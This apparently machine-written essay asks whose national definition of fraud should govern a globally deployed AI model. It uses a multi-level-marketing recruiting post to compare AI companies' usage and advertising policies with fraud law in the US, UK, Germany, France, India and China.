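# Whose law should define fraud for a globally deployed AI model?

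## Why does it matter whose law defines fraud for an AI model?

Fraud, in the broadest sense, means getting money or some other advantage from people by deceiving them. AI companies forbid their customers to use AI models for it. Legal systems agree on this broad sense but differ on how dishonest the speaker has to be, whether anyone has to lose money, and whether some kinds of selling are risky enough to ban even when the seller tells the truth. A company that offers one model to the whole world therefore has to decide, or leave to chance, which country's definition the model applies.

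Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a social media post recruiting sellers for a food supplement company. The company uses multi-level direct selling, in which independent sellers sell to consumers away from shops and also earn from the sales or purchases of the people they recruit. The user wants the post to mention earning $2,000 last month and to add that anyone can do the same for the price of a starter kit. The post is lawful where the user lives, but many of the user's followers live in another country, where a prosecutor could use it in court as evidence of promoting a pyramid scheme. The rewards in a pyramid scheme come mainly from recruiting participants, not from sales to real customers, and countries differ on where lawful multi-level selling ends and a pyramid scheme begins. The AI company's only written rule on the subject amounts to "no fraud", which doesn't tell the model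 whether to write the post.

### What a court has to find

Lawyers break a crime or a civil wrong into elements, the separate facts that someone must prove before a court will call conduct by that name. If one element is missing the case fails, however bad the rest looks. For fraud, the traditional list in common-law countries (England and the countries that built on its law, including the United States) comes from the civil wrong of deceit:

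1. a false statement of fact;
2. knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness, meaning indifference to whether it is true;
3. intent that another person rely on it;
4. reliance by that person;
5. loss as a result.

This list is hard to apply to the recruiting post. "I made $2,000 last month" is a statement of fact, but "anyone can do the same" is closer to a prediction. A user who copies the company's income figures and honestly believes them has not committed deceit, even if the figures are wrong. And when the model writes the draft, nobody has read it yet, so nobody has relied on it or lost anything. A model that applied the list literally would never find fraud in a draft. It needs a looser test, whether the draft would form part of a fraud once the user posted it, and applying that test means guessing what the user knows and what readers will do. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues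 (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of ways to design AI systems that follow the law, add that concepts built around human minds, such as intent, do not necessarily suit AI systems.

The elements of fraud are also less settled than a numbered list suggests. In the UK Supreme Court case *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016), a man injured at work had grossly exaggerated his back injury. His employer's insurer suspected this and had surveillance video, but it settled in 2003 for about £135,000 because a judge might have believed him. Neighbours later came forward, and a court put the true value of the claim at £14,720. The trial judge set the settlement aside, but the Court of Appeal restored it, essentially because the insurer had not been taken in. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, holding that the lie has to induce the victim to act but the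 victim does not have to believe it. So English judges applying English law disagreed as recently as 2016 about what it takes to rely on a lie. A rule that simply bans "fraud" leaves such questions open, and also leaves open which country's judges should answer them.

### Four things people call fraud

The word covers at least four different legal ideas, and the post could fall foul of one and not another.

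Fraud can be a crime, which the state prosecutes and punishes. It can also be a civil wrong, for which the victim sues to get money back or to escape a contract. The UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, notes in its entry on the civil wrong that the two have similar elements. But common-law criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the trial judge in the Hayward case applied the ordinary civil test, the balance of probability, bearing in mind that fraud is unusual. The same post, on the same evidence, could therefore lead to both an acquittal and a successful lawsuit.

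Consumer-protection law also bans misleading practices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". As the FTC (2016) restates its test, a seller breaks this rule by saying, leaving out or doing something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it would probably affect the consumer's decision. The test as stated leaves out most of what a deceit claim requires. It doesn't mention knowledge or intent, and "likely to mislead" doesn't require that anyone has yet been fooled or lost money. The user who honestly repeated bad income figures is probably safe from a deceit claim but may still have broken this rule. When a seller aims a message mainly at one group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's point of view, so a post aimed at people who have just lost their jobs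 may fail the test even if the same words aimed at accountants would pass.

The fourth idea is selling without permission, where the seller may not have lied at all. Financial advice is the easiest example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has terms of service that bar users from relying on the service to buy or sell securities or to give or receive advice about them. Its stated reason is that it is not a broker-dealer or registered investment adviser under the securities laws of the United States or any other jurisdiction. That reason applies even if the advice is good. People often call unlicensed selling fraud, perhaps because unlicensed sellers so often turn out to be dishonest, but the legal objection is to the missing licence.

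These four ideas involve two kinds of rule. A deception rule forbids misleading people, whatever the seller offers. The crime of fraud, the civil wrong and the consumer-protection ban are all deception rules. A permission rule forbids selling or promoting something without a licence or approval, or forbids it altogether, even when every statement is true. Licensing requirements are permission rules, and so is a flat ban on promoting pyramid schemes, because even an honest advertisement for one would break it.

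Under a deception rule, a model can do useful work without information about where anyone is. It can ask whether the $2,000 is real, suggest saying what a typical seller earns, and decline to invent a testimonial. These steps make the post safer under almost any country's deception rules, though they do not guarantee that it complies with all of them. Under a permission rule, better wording does not help, because the same truthful sentence can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The model therefore needs information about which country the post will reach.

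### Where a definition enters the system

An AI model can end up with one country's definition of fraud even if nobody at the company chose it. The definition can enter at several points.

An AI company's most visible rules are in its usage policy, which is published and sets out what customers may do with the company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids generating content for "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams" but does not define these terms. A model specification is a published document that describes how the company wants the model itself to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction between rules for the model and rules for the people using it.

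*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the equivalent document for Anthropic's models, places the recruiting post under harm avoidance rather than honesty. Its strict honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts as its own view, so persuasive writing on request is not a lie by the model. Helping a user mislead others is instead a matter of weighing costs and benefits. Legality also matters, because Claude is meant to follow an operator's reasonable instructions as an employee would, short of serious violations such as being asked to behave illegally. But a model often doesn't know which country's law applies, as an employee generally would.

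Training turns these documents into behaviour. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes policy staff working with the teams that train the model, sometimes by updating reward models, which score the model's answers during training. Whoever decides whether a helpful answer to the recruiting request deserves a high or low score has in effect decided whether the request is fraud. Anthropic's job advertisement *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams* asks for someone to translate policy into "technical artifacts and training signals" and to write the guidelines behind automated classifiers. The schemes it lists include phishing, romance scams and advance-fee fraud. These depend on plain lies, and it is hard to think of a legal system that would defend them, so the choice of law hardly matters for most of the analyst's work. It starts to matter with requests like the recruiting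 post, which somebody will label whether or not they have thought about foreign law.

Classifiers are separate systems that check what goes into and comes out of the model, and how they are built affects how easily their definition of fraud can be changed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the usual method. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to imitate the labels without ever receiving the policy text. If the labellers had an American definition of a pyramid scheme in mind, the classifier learns that definition, but it isn't written down anywhere in the classifier, and changing it means retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy together with the content and reason from one to the other. A business could therefore supply one fraud policy for German traffic and another for Brazilian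 traffic, and revise either without retraining. OpenAI says this approach is slow and compute-intensive, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that safety reasoning of this kind has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its own launches. Still, the approach makes it possible to apply different definitions in different countries, so a company that says it cannot do so is mostly talking about expense.

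The last way a legal definition of fraud can enter is through instructions given while the model is running. An operator, a business that builds a product on the model, can write that all its sellers work in Mexico and that posts must meet Mexican rules. The developer can also intervene at this stage. When a classifier flags a suspected violation, Anthropic can add instructions to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. These layers can conflict. A model could follow the operator's instructions and write the post, but a classifier trained on another country's definition of fraud could block it.

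### Four parties, possibly four countries

At least four parties have a stake in the post: the developer that trained the model, the operator that built the product, the user who asked for the post, and the audience that will read it. The developer might be in California, the operator in Ireland, the user in Mexico and most of the readers in Spain. In a very similar example, Kolt and colleagues say a law-following system would avoid fraudulent representations when marketing a product. They then list the places whose law might apply, including those of the developer, the operator, the user, the servers and the people affected, and ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them.

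The model has the best information about the parties who matter least to the purpose of fraud law. The developer's location is known, the operator may state its own, and the user's connection gives some indication of where the user is. But deception rules exist to protect the audience, which is not in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant "rarely knows" the user's full situation or intent, or what will happen to the output afterwards. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. The comparison is good up to a point, but a contractor works on one site, under one code, and can inspect the site.

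### Judging the industry or judging the claim

One attractive way to avoid these difficulties is to judge only what the post tells people, not whether multi-level selling is fraud. Anthropic appears to have moved towards this approach. In an earlier version of its policy, it banned "multi-level marketing or pyramid schemes" as a category, under the heading of deceptive content. Anthropic now states that its rules do not categorically prohibit any line of business, and it names pyramid schemes only as an example of deceptive or abusive practices. Similarly, under OpenAI's specification, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

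Judging the industry is simple, and it does not require the model to check income figures it cannot verify. If most recruiting posts in a trade mislead people, refusing all of them might protect more readers than trying to pick out the honest ones. But judging the industry also labels a business as deceptive even though it may be lawful where the user, the operator and every reader live, and it denies the honest seller help with a truthful post. Judging the claim seems better overall.

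It does not settle whose test to use, though. Suppose the user changes the post to read "my best month brought in $2,000", which is true but omits that most months brought in nothing. A reader suing for deceit would have to show that the half-truth amounted to a false statement, that the user meant people to rely on it, and that the reader did so and lost money. The FTC would ask whether the sentence was likely to mislead a reasonable reader about something that mattered to the decision to join, and it probably was. A regulator elsewhere might assume a warier or more trusting reader. The model can improve the post by adding the bad months, but the post would still be illegal if the readers' country bans this kind of recruiting outright.

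## What do AI companies' rules say about whose law applies?

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid fraud and require their customers to obey the law, but neither company's rules settle which country's definition of fraud a model should use. Anthropic refers customers to the law of their own jurisdiction. OpenAI instructs its models not to break the law, and relies mostly on systems outside the model to catch scams. OpenAI's rules for advertisements in ChatGPT are much more specific. Advertisers must follow the rules of the places they target, and with few exceptions OpenAI accepts financial, medical and legal advertisers only in the United States.

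### What the rules count as fraud

Anthropic puts fraud in a section on fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, alongside counterfeit goods, spam, forged documents and deceptive products. The ban covers generating content for a fraud as well as carrying one out, so a draft can violate it before anyone has read it. But the section doesn't list the elements of fraud, so the user who wants the recruiting post has to decide whether a false income figure must be a deliberate lie, and whether a reader must lose money, for the post to be fraudulent.

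An earlier version, effective June 6, 2024, came closer to stating an element of fraud. Anthropic banned content for a list of things that began with fraud and ended with malware, followed by the words "that can result in direct financial or psychological harm". It is unclear whether those words qualified the whole list or only malware. If they qualified the whole list, Anthropic counted something as fraud only if it could cause such harm. The current version omits the phrase, so it is somewhat broader, at least on paper.

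Another rule in the same section of the current policy applies more directly to the recruiting post. Anthropic forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, for example because of their age, a disability or their economic situation, and it lists pyramid schemes among them, alongside predatory lending and abusive debt collection. A practice can be abusive without being deceptive, so a truthful advertisement for a pyramid scheme would presumably still break this rule. Anthropic therefore bans pyramid schemes in every country, but it does not define them, so the ban does not resolve the disagreement between countries over what counts as one.

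Some of the narrower rules are easier to apply across countries. Anthropic bans creating or spreading false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. The ban doesn't mention intent, loss or place, so if the user asked for a line claiming that the supplement cures diabetes, the model could apply it without finding out where anyone lives. The policy also bans fake reviews and fake personas. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company as saying that the new section containing this ban covers deceptive activity "of any kind (whether political or commercial)". A model can usually tell when it is inventing a satisfied customer, which is much easier than telling whether a compensation plan is a fraud under Spanish law.

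OpenAI comes closest to a definition in its rules for advertisers, not in its instructions to the model. Its *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, prohibit ads that "deceive, defraud, or exploit users" to get money, personal information or other valuable assets. The examples include impersonating a trusted brand, guaranteeing financial returns, and sending people to phishing sites or unverified messaging channels. The rule defines fraud by its method and purpose. It doesn't require anyone to have relied on the deception or lost anything, because it has to apply to ads checked before they run. It is also partly circular, because it uses the word "defraud". The example of guaranteed returns is probably the most useful part, because a reviewer can recognise a guarantee from the wording alone. The recruiting post's "Anyone can do the same" is not quite a guarantee, but it would probably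 break OpenAI's separate ban on unfounded claims about outcomes and ads that exaggerate results.

### Whose jurisdiction is "yours"?

Anthropic's universal standards, the prohibitions that apply to every user, begin with a ban on illegal activity. After a few examples, Anthropic also bans violating any other applicable laws or regulations "in your jurisdiction". Anyone applying this rule has to decide who "you" refers to and which laws are "applicable".

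In the policy, "you" means anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including businesses that build on Claude and the people who use what those businesses build. In the example with an operator in Ireland, a user in Mexico and most readers in Spain, "you" includes both the operator and the user, so the clause refers to both Irish and Mexican law. The Spanish readers submit nothing to Claude, so the clause covers Spanish law only if that law counts as "applicable" because Spain claims authority over posts aimed at people in Spain. A lawyer might well read the clause that way, but an ordinary user would more likely check only the Mexican rules.

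The clause is also contractually binding, because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the usage policy part of the company's agreement with each person who uses its consumer products. A user who breaks a local advertising law with Claude's help has therefore also broken that agreement, and Anthropic can respond afterward with a warning or by limiting, suspending or ending access. The policy is less help in deciding how Claude should respond to a request, because it governs what customers do and not what Claude should write. The two can differ, and the company notes that a block by its real-time safeguards does not by itself mean that the user violated the policy.

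Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic takes different approaches to local law, sometimes within a few lines. It bans producing or selling controlled substances "illegally", so a licensed pharmacy can use Claude wherever its trade is lawful. The next item bans engaging in or facilitating human trafficking or prostitution, without the word "illegally". Prostitution is lawful in some countries, including Germany and New Zealand. On a literal reading, a licensed German brothel breaks Anthropic's rule against illegal activity while complying with German law. The same item in Anthropic's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) referred to "illegal services" such as trafficking or prostitution, which made the assumption that both are crimes more explicit.

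Anthropic's child safety rules, by contrast, set a single worldwide standard by treating anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction". Its fraud rules neither set a worldwide standard nor state that local law does not override it. That may have been deliberate, since fraud is harder to define than an age limit, but it leaves readers without guidance when a country's law is looser or stricter than their own idea of fraud.

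The most detailed rules on local law cover what Anthropic calls high-risk uses, which include personalised recommendations to buy or sell particular investments. As a worldwide minimum, a qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches a client who might rely on it, and the client must know that AI helped produce it. The reviewer must hold a licence "where applicable law requires one". If local law conflicts with these requirements or adds to them, users should follow local law. The requirements do not cover general education, such as explaining how investing works.

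This arrangement handles permission rules fairly well. A firm needs a licensed reviewer if its country licenses investment advisers and a competent one if it doesn't, and Anthropic doesn't have to list which countries are which. Anthropic could have written the fraud section the same way, with a minimum standard of honesty everywhere and a duty to follow stricter local rules. The general clause on applicable laws may be meant to do this, but if so, it covers only the jurisdictions of people who type into Claude.

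### How multi-level marketing left the list

Anthropic's older policies banned all multi-level marketing, so the question of whose law applies to direct selling hardly arose. The table compares three versions of the policies.

| In force from | Content for fraud | Multi-level selling | Betting | Obeying the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | Banned | Banned along with pyramid schemes, as deceptive content | "Gamble or bet on sports" banned | "Any illegal activity" banned, no place mentioned |
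| June 6, 2024 | Banned, with a reference to possible harm | Banned along with pyramid schemes and "other deceptive business models" | No separate ban | "Any illegal activity" banned, no place mentioned |
| November 12, 2026 | Banned, as are undertaking and facilitating fraud | Not named; pyramid schemes are an example of exploitation | No separate ban | Ban on breaking applicable laws "in your jurisdiction" |

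Another version took effect in between, on September 15, 2025, so some differences in the last row may date from before November 2026.

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered multi-level marketing and pyramid schemes in a single item, between misleading reviews and plagiarism. It put gambling and sports betting under illegal or highly regulated goods and services, the same heading as weapons and human trafficking, and made no exception for users in countries with licensed bookmakers. The only country the policy named was the United States, whose law enforcement agencies could use Anthropic's products for a short list of purposes, such as summarizing documents and searching for missing people. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced that agencies in more countries could do the same.

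By June 2024, Anthropic had removed the betting line and rewritten the ban on multi-level marketing. The new ban covered multi-level marketing, pyramid schemes and "other deceptive business models", and it ended by describing businesses that push people hard to buy or take advantage of those who join. The word "other" implies that multi-level marketing is deceptive by nature. A seller for a lawful company could have argued that the ending limits the whole phrase, so the ban covers only high-pressure or exploitative multi-level marketing. Both readings are possible, but only the second would allow an honest recruiting post.

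The same version also banned promoting payday loans, title loans and other high-interest, short-term lending that exploits vulnerable people. The current policy uses the term "predatory lending" instead. In both cases the company replaced a named product with a kind of conduct, or at least with a term that condemns the conduct without specifying the product.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why multi-level marketing disappeared. Its 2024 announcement mentions neither direct selling nor betting, and its *Usage policy update* (2025), which summarises some of the changes that took effect that September, doesn't mention direct selling either. The 2025 announcement does explain a rather similar change. Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content, but users told it that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. It replaced the ban with narrower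 rules against deceptive or disruptive political uses and against targeting voters.

The same reasoning would fit direct selling, and a little more evidence supports this reading. ConductAtlas, which collects companies' policies and summarises the changes by machine, lists the sentence about not categorically prohibiting any industry as new in the version dated November 12, 2026. But this reading is an inference from timing and resemblance. In 2025 the company also cited regulatory developments and its own enforcement priorities as reasons for revising the policy, and either might explain the change.

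The revision made the choice of law harder to avoid. A company that refuses all multi-level marketing doesn't need to know where the seller's followers live. Once it allows the lawful kind but still refuses pyramid schemes, it has to tell the two apart, usually by consulting some country's law.

### OpenAI's instructions to the model

OpenAI addresses its rule about legality to the model itself. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, thezvi lists "Comply with applicable laws" among the platform rules, then the highest level of instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company renamed this level "root" and placed it above system messages, the instructions that OpenAI itself adds to conversations. In the specification of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) describes root rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour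 that would "violate laws". No system message, developer or user can override them. In principle, then, OpenAI would have to change its root rules to tell a deployed model to ignore some country's fraud law, because a system message would not be enough.

This rule is strong, but it doesn't specify which laws it covers. Someone still has to decide which laws apply to a post written in Mexico for readers in Spain, and OpenAI's stated goals for the specification can lead to different answers. One goal is to prevent serious harm to users or others, which suggests looking at the law that protects the people who might lose money. Another is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. For that goal, the relevant laws are those of countries that can punish OpenAI, which may not be the countries where a scam's victims live.

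OpenAI allows some national differences. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it lets localisation override only its guidelines, the weakest level of its principles, which cover things like tone. It makes an exception for legal compliance. A country's law can therefore change the model's behaviour in ways that local tastes cannot. For example, the model might refuse recruiting posts for multi-level selling in a country that has outlawed such posts, but it shouldn't refuse them in a country where people merely look down on multi-level selling.

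OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes it makes to the behaviour of its own consumer products because of local laws, especially changes that could affect fundamental human rights. It encourages businesses that build on its models to do the same but does not require them to. If a direct-selling company's chatbot refuses to help a seller with a post because of a law, the seller may never learn that a law was the reason, or which country's law it was.

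The model plays a smaller part in handling fraud than the root rule suggests. OpenAI tells the model to refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour, but adds that some abuses banned by its usage policies, such as spamming and scamming, are hard to handle through the model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the content afterwards. It deals with these mainly "at a system level", meaning outside the model. This is reasonable, since monitoring across an account can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. But it also means that the working definition of a scam sits largely in those other systems, and the specification contains little about what OpenAI regards as one.

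When a user's intentions are unclear and nothing else rules the request out, the model should normally assume the best and help. It should never ask users to clarify their intent to decide whether to refuse. This affects the recruiting post because the law of deceit depends heavily on what the user knows and means, yet the model should not decide whether to help by asking if the user intends to mislead people. The instruction doesn't obviously prevent it from asking where the readers live, since that question is about facts rather than motives.

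One of OpenAI's worked examples touches on local law. A user asks for a German translation of two questions, whether cannabis is legal "here" and where to get it. OpenAI says the model should translate them without first finding out where "here" is. This falls under a general permission to translate, summarise or correct sensitive text that users supply. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content, so changing its form adds very little risk.

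That reasoning fits the cannabis question better than it would fit an advertisement, because the risk in an advertisement comes from who reads it. If the user in Mexico wrote the recruiting post and asked only for a German translation, the user would gain no new information, but the post would gain readers in Germany and Austria and could come under those countries' laws. The permission overrides only OpenAI's rules on restricted and sensitive content, and the model should not use it to improve instructions for illicit activities. Whether those limits allow the translation depends on whose law determines what is illicit.

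Later updates appear to have changed little here. In March 2026, OpenAI still counted avoiding violations of law among the hard rules that users and developers cannot override. According to the release notes, the December 18, 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users. The August 18, 2026 update added more on teenagers, clarified how the model should handle false premises, and introduced a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits. Both updates also made smaller edits, but the notes list no change to the rule on applicable laws.

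### The stricter rules for advertisers

OpenAI's advertising rules require advertisers to comply with legal requirements in the regions where they "operate and target advertising". They also prohibit advertisers from misrepresenting where they are based or which markets they are eligible to advertise in. Where an advertiser operates and where it aims its ads are both connecting factors, meaning facts that tie a case to one country's law. If the recruiting post were an ad in ChatGPT, placed by a Mexican seller for people in Spain, the seller would have to meet both Mexican and Spanish rules.

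By contrast, when OpenAI explains why some of the model's rules may need to vary, it mentions the product in which the model appears and characteristics of the user, such as age. It does not mention the people who read what the user writes. The reason for the difference is probably practical. OpenAI shows the ads itself, so it can tell roughly where the people seeing them are, and it can require paperwork from businesses that want to buy space. It can do neither when a user copies a draft out of a chat window and posts it somewhere.

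For several regulated trades, OpenAI goes further and hardly relies on foreign law. In the United States, it may accept approved financial advertisers case by case, for products including bank accounts, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and brokerage services, and may ask them for proof of a licence. Elsewhere, it prohibits financial ads unless it approves them. Approved health advertisers in the United States can promote products and services such as health insurance, dental care and dietary supplements, while health ads outside the country are "generally prohibited". Lawyers can advertise only if they are licensed in the United States.

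OpenAI mostly declines to carry a Brazilian bank's ads, however honest they are and whatever licence the bank holds in Brazil. This is not quite the same as applying American law to everyone, because OpenAI does not measure the bank against American banking rules. The company describes the current categories as an early phase and expects to allow more as its "safeguards, review systems, and compliance infrastructure mature", which suggests that it has not yet built the means to check foreign advertisers. The result still favours American businesses, but whether that amounts to exporting American norms is a separate question.

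OpenAI's ban on gambling ads, by contrast, has no American exception. In every country, it refuses ads for casinos, sports betting, lotteries and poker sites with cash prizes, even from operators with a government licence. A casino resort can advertise its hotel rooms if gambling is not the focus. OpenAI attributes its stricter standards in regulated and sensitive categories to user trust and "brand safety", which means keeping advertisers and the product away from embarrassing associations. It does not present the ban as a finding that gambling is fraudulent. A company can therefore ban something worldwide out of commercial caution, without taking a view on whose law is right.

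OpenAI's ad rules would put the supplement company in the recruiting example at a disadvantage to a supermarket brand, for a reason unrelated to honesty. OpenAI bars wellness ads with unsubstantiated health claims, and its examples include supplements marketed with unsupported claims "outside major retail channels". The products it may allow when the ad makes no medical claims include supplements "widely sold through major retailers". Direct sellers, by definition, don't sell through shops, so a modest ad from one fits neither example.

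It is also unclear how OpenAI's rules apply to the recruiting message itself. OpenAI does not list multi-level selling as a disallowed category, but it prohibits ads for individual job listings, and an invitation to become an independent seller looks much like a job listing. ChatGPT might well help a user write a truthful version of the post, and OpenAI might then refuse to run it as an ad. The two decisions are consistent if the first is about helping a user and the second is about what the company wants to be paid to show people.

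### Who has to know the law

Each company's rules implicitly make someone responsible for the legal research. Anthropic's rules leave it to customers, so both the operator and the user who asks for the recruiting post are supposed to know what local law allows. They may know roughly where the readers are, but someone who sells supplements part-time is unlikely to know Spanish consumer law. OpenAI's root rule leaves the research to the model, which can probably summarize Spanish consumer law fairly well but often doesn't know that the post is going to Spain.

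Advertisers are in the best position of the three because they choose the audience, they know where they operate, and a business with an advertising budget can usually pay for legal advice. OpenAI still uses language models and classifiers to review each ad and the web page it links to before the ad runs, and human reviewers handle difficult cases. OpenAI keeps checking after approval and can pause or remove an ad.

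Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, by Askell and Carlsmith, the model should also weigh the harm of helping a user mislead others. This gives Claude a reason to consider the readers in Spain, who are missing from the usage policy's clause on jurisdiction. But that reason only concerns whether the post deceives them, and it gives Claude no way of knowing that an honest post is unlawful where they live.

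| Rules | Is fraud defined? | Whose law? | What is banned worldwide? | Who must know the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | No, examples only | That of the customer's jurisdiction | Fraud and pyramid schemes, neither defined | The customer, whether operator or user |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Leaves scams mainly to the usage policies | "Applicable" law | Facilitating illicit behaviour | The model |
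| OpenAI's ad policies, November 2026 | Partly, by method and purpose | That of the places where the advertiser operates and aims its ads | Deceptive ads and gambling ads | The advertiser, with checks by OpenAI |

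## How do legal systems define fraud, and which elements do they share?

Anthropic and OpenAI leave the elements of fraud mostly unstated, so anyone applying their rules has to find the elements elsewhere, most obviously in national law. Most legal systems agree on a central case, in which someone lies to another person about something that matters to that person's decision, in order to get money or property. They agree on much less beyond that. An English court can convict someone even if nobody believed the lie, but a German court has to find that somebody suffered a financial loss, and French criminal law generally requires more than a lie.

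Suppose a seller tells a buyer that an investment fund returned 12% last year, knowing that it returned 4%. The buyer invests because of the 12% figure but loses no money, because the fund units are worth exactly what they cost.

### Crimes that do not depend on the victim

Federal prosecutors in the United States rely heavily on the mail and wire fraud statutes, which cover schemes that use the post or interstate communications such as phone calls and the internet. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court divided wire fraud into three parts: devising a scheme, to obtain money or property, by means of false or fraudulent pretences, representations or promises. Courts also require an intent to defraud. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must also be material. A false statement is generally material if it naturally tends to influence,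 or could influence, the decision of whoever receives it. Because the statutes punish the scheme whether or not it succeeds, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie.

Until 2025, US federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the defendant also had to intend to make the victim poorer. Stamatios Kousisis managed the painting of a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia for a company called Alpha. To win the work, he told Pennsylvania's transport department that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a business that qualified as disadvantaged. In fact, that business only passed invoices along for a fee. The department was satisfied with the painting, and Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The defendants argued that the department had received everything of value that it paid for.

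All nine justices upheld the convictions in *Kousisis v. United States*, though two did not fully join the main opinion. The majority found that the statute does not mention loss and that older case law did not settle on requiring it. In an 1840 Maine case, a man traded away a horse by pretending it was one known as "the Charley", and the court upheld his conviction even though he insisted that the horse he gave was just as good. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury in such cases as having spent money in reliance on lies.

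Under the UK Parliament's *Fraud Act 2006*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of making a gain, causing a loss or exposing someone to a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading, and the person making it must know that it is or might be. The intended gain or loss must be in money or other property, but the Home Office (2006) explains in its notes to the Act that it doesn't have to happen. If someone dishonestly pays with a misused credit card, for example, it doesn't matter whether the shopkeeper is deceived.

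English law can also apply before anyone has read the lie. It is a separate offence to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud, and "article" includes electronic data. The Home Office gives the example of computer files containing draft letters for advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays a fee to obtain a larger sum that never arrives. So the fact that nobody has yet relied on the draft recruiting post matters less in England than under the traditional law of deceit, though liability still depends on what the person making the draft knows.

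Dishonesty is the hardest element of English fraud to define. In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a dispute over a gambler's winnings, the UK Supreme Court rejected an older test that let defendants off if they did not realise that ordinary people would call their conduct dishonest. A jury now decides what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, then judges the conduct by the standards of what the court called "ordinary decent people". The Home Office's notes still give the older test because they date from 2006, so a model that learned English law from them would get this element wrong.

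The court gave the example of a visitor from a country with free public transport who rides an English bus without paying. The visitor isn't dishonest, because they genuinely believe the bus is free. The court was much less sympathetic to a man in an earlier case who knowingly kept an overpayment because he thought it was acceptable to take advantage of bookmakers. The jury considers the facts as the defendant believed them to be, but judges honesty by local standards. By the same reasoning, a seller who misreads the fund's accounts may be honest, but a seller who inflates returns isn't excused by coming from a place where everybody does so.

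### Crimes that require a deceived victim

Section 263 of Germany's Criminal Code (*Strafgesetzbuch*) defines fraud as damaging another person's assets by causing or maintaining a mistake, with the aim of gaining an unlawful financial benefit. The offender must do so by presenting false facts or by distorting or suppressing true ones. A 1957 East German edition of the code has the same wording but different penalties. German courts also require the mistaken person to do something with their assets, such as paying, which the text only implies. The deception must cause the mistake, the mistake must cause the person's act, and that act must cause a loss.

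German courts measure the loss by comparing the victim's overall wealth just before and just after the transaction. In 1961, the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a salesman who told farmers they were getting a special price on milking machines when they were paying the normal one. It held that a farmer who received a machine worth the money had not suffered a loss merely by missing out on a bargain. A buyer can still suffer a loss if, for example, they can't use the machine for the intended purpose or have to take financially ruinous steps to pay for it.

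French law is stricter about the method of deception. Article 313-1 of the Penal Code defines *escroquerie*, the main fraud offence, as deceiving a person by using a false name or status, by abusing a genuine status, or by fraudulent manoeuvres. The deception must lead the victim to hand over money or property, provide a service or take on a legal obligation, to their own or someone else's detriment. French courts have long held that a lie, even in writing, is not a fraudulent manoeuvre unless something outside it lends it credibility, such as a forged document or an accomplice who backs it up. But they have often read "detriment" broadly, treating the victim's lack of free consent to the payment as sufficient.

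India replaced its colonial-era penal code in July 2024 with the *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita*, enacted in 2023, but section 318 of the new code keeps the old definition of cheating almost word for word. A person cheats by deceiving someone and thereby fraudulently or dishonestly inducing them to deliver property. A person also cheats by intentionally inducing a deceived person to do something they would not otherwise have done, if the act causes harm or is likely to. Dishonestly concealing facts counts as deception. In one of the statute's illustrations, a seller uses a false sample to persuade a customer to buy and pay for goods, whose value is not specified.

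China's Criminal Law has the shortest definition of the group. Article 266 punishes defrauding others of public or private property if the amount is "relatively large", with heavier penalties for larger amounts, up to life imprisonment. Courts and scholars supply the other elements, usually invented facts or concealed truth, a mistaken victim who hands over property as a result, and an aim of taking the property unlawfully. In 2011, the country's highest court and highest prosecution office set the minimum amount at between 3,000 and 10,000 yuan, with each province choosing the exact figure. Under the same rules, if investigators can't establish how much the victims lost, someone who sent 5,000 or more fraudulent messages can be guilty of attempted fraud on that basis alone.

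Germany, France and India also punish attempted fraud, so a liar whom nobody believes can still be punished. But an attempt still requires fraudulent intent. In Germany, for example, a seller who honestly thinks the buyer is getting full value is not trying to cause a loss.

### Rules that do not depend on what the seller knew

Consumer-protection law drops most of these requirements. The test in the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception does not depend on what the seller knew. The FTC treats injury and materiality as the same concept, so the consumer's "detriment" mentioned in the statement need not be a loss. It is enough that people would probably have chosen differently without the deception.

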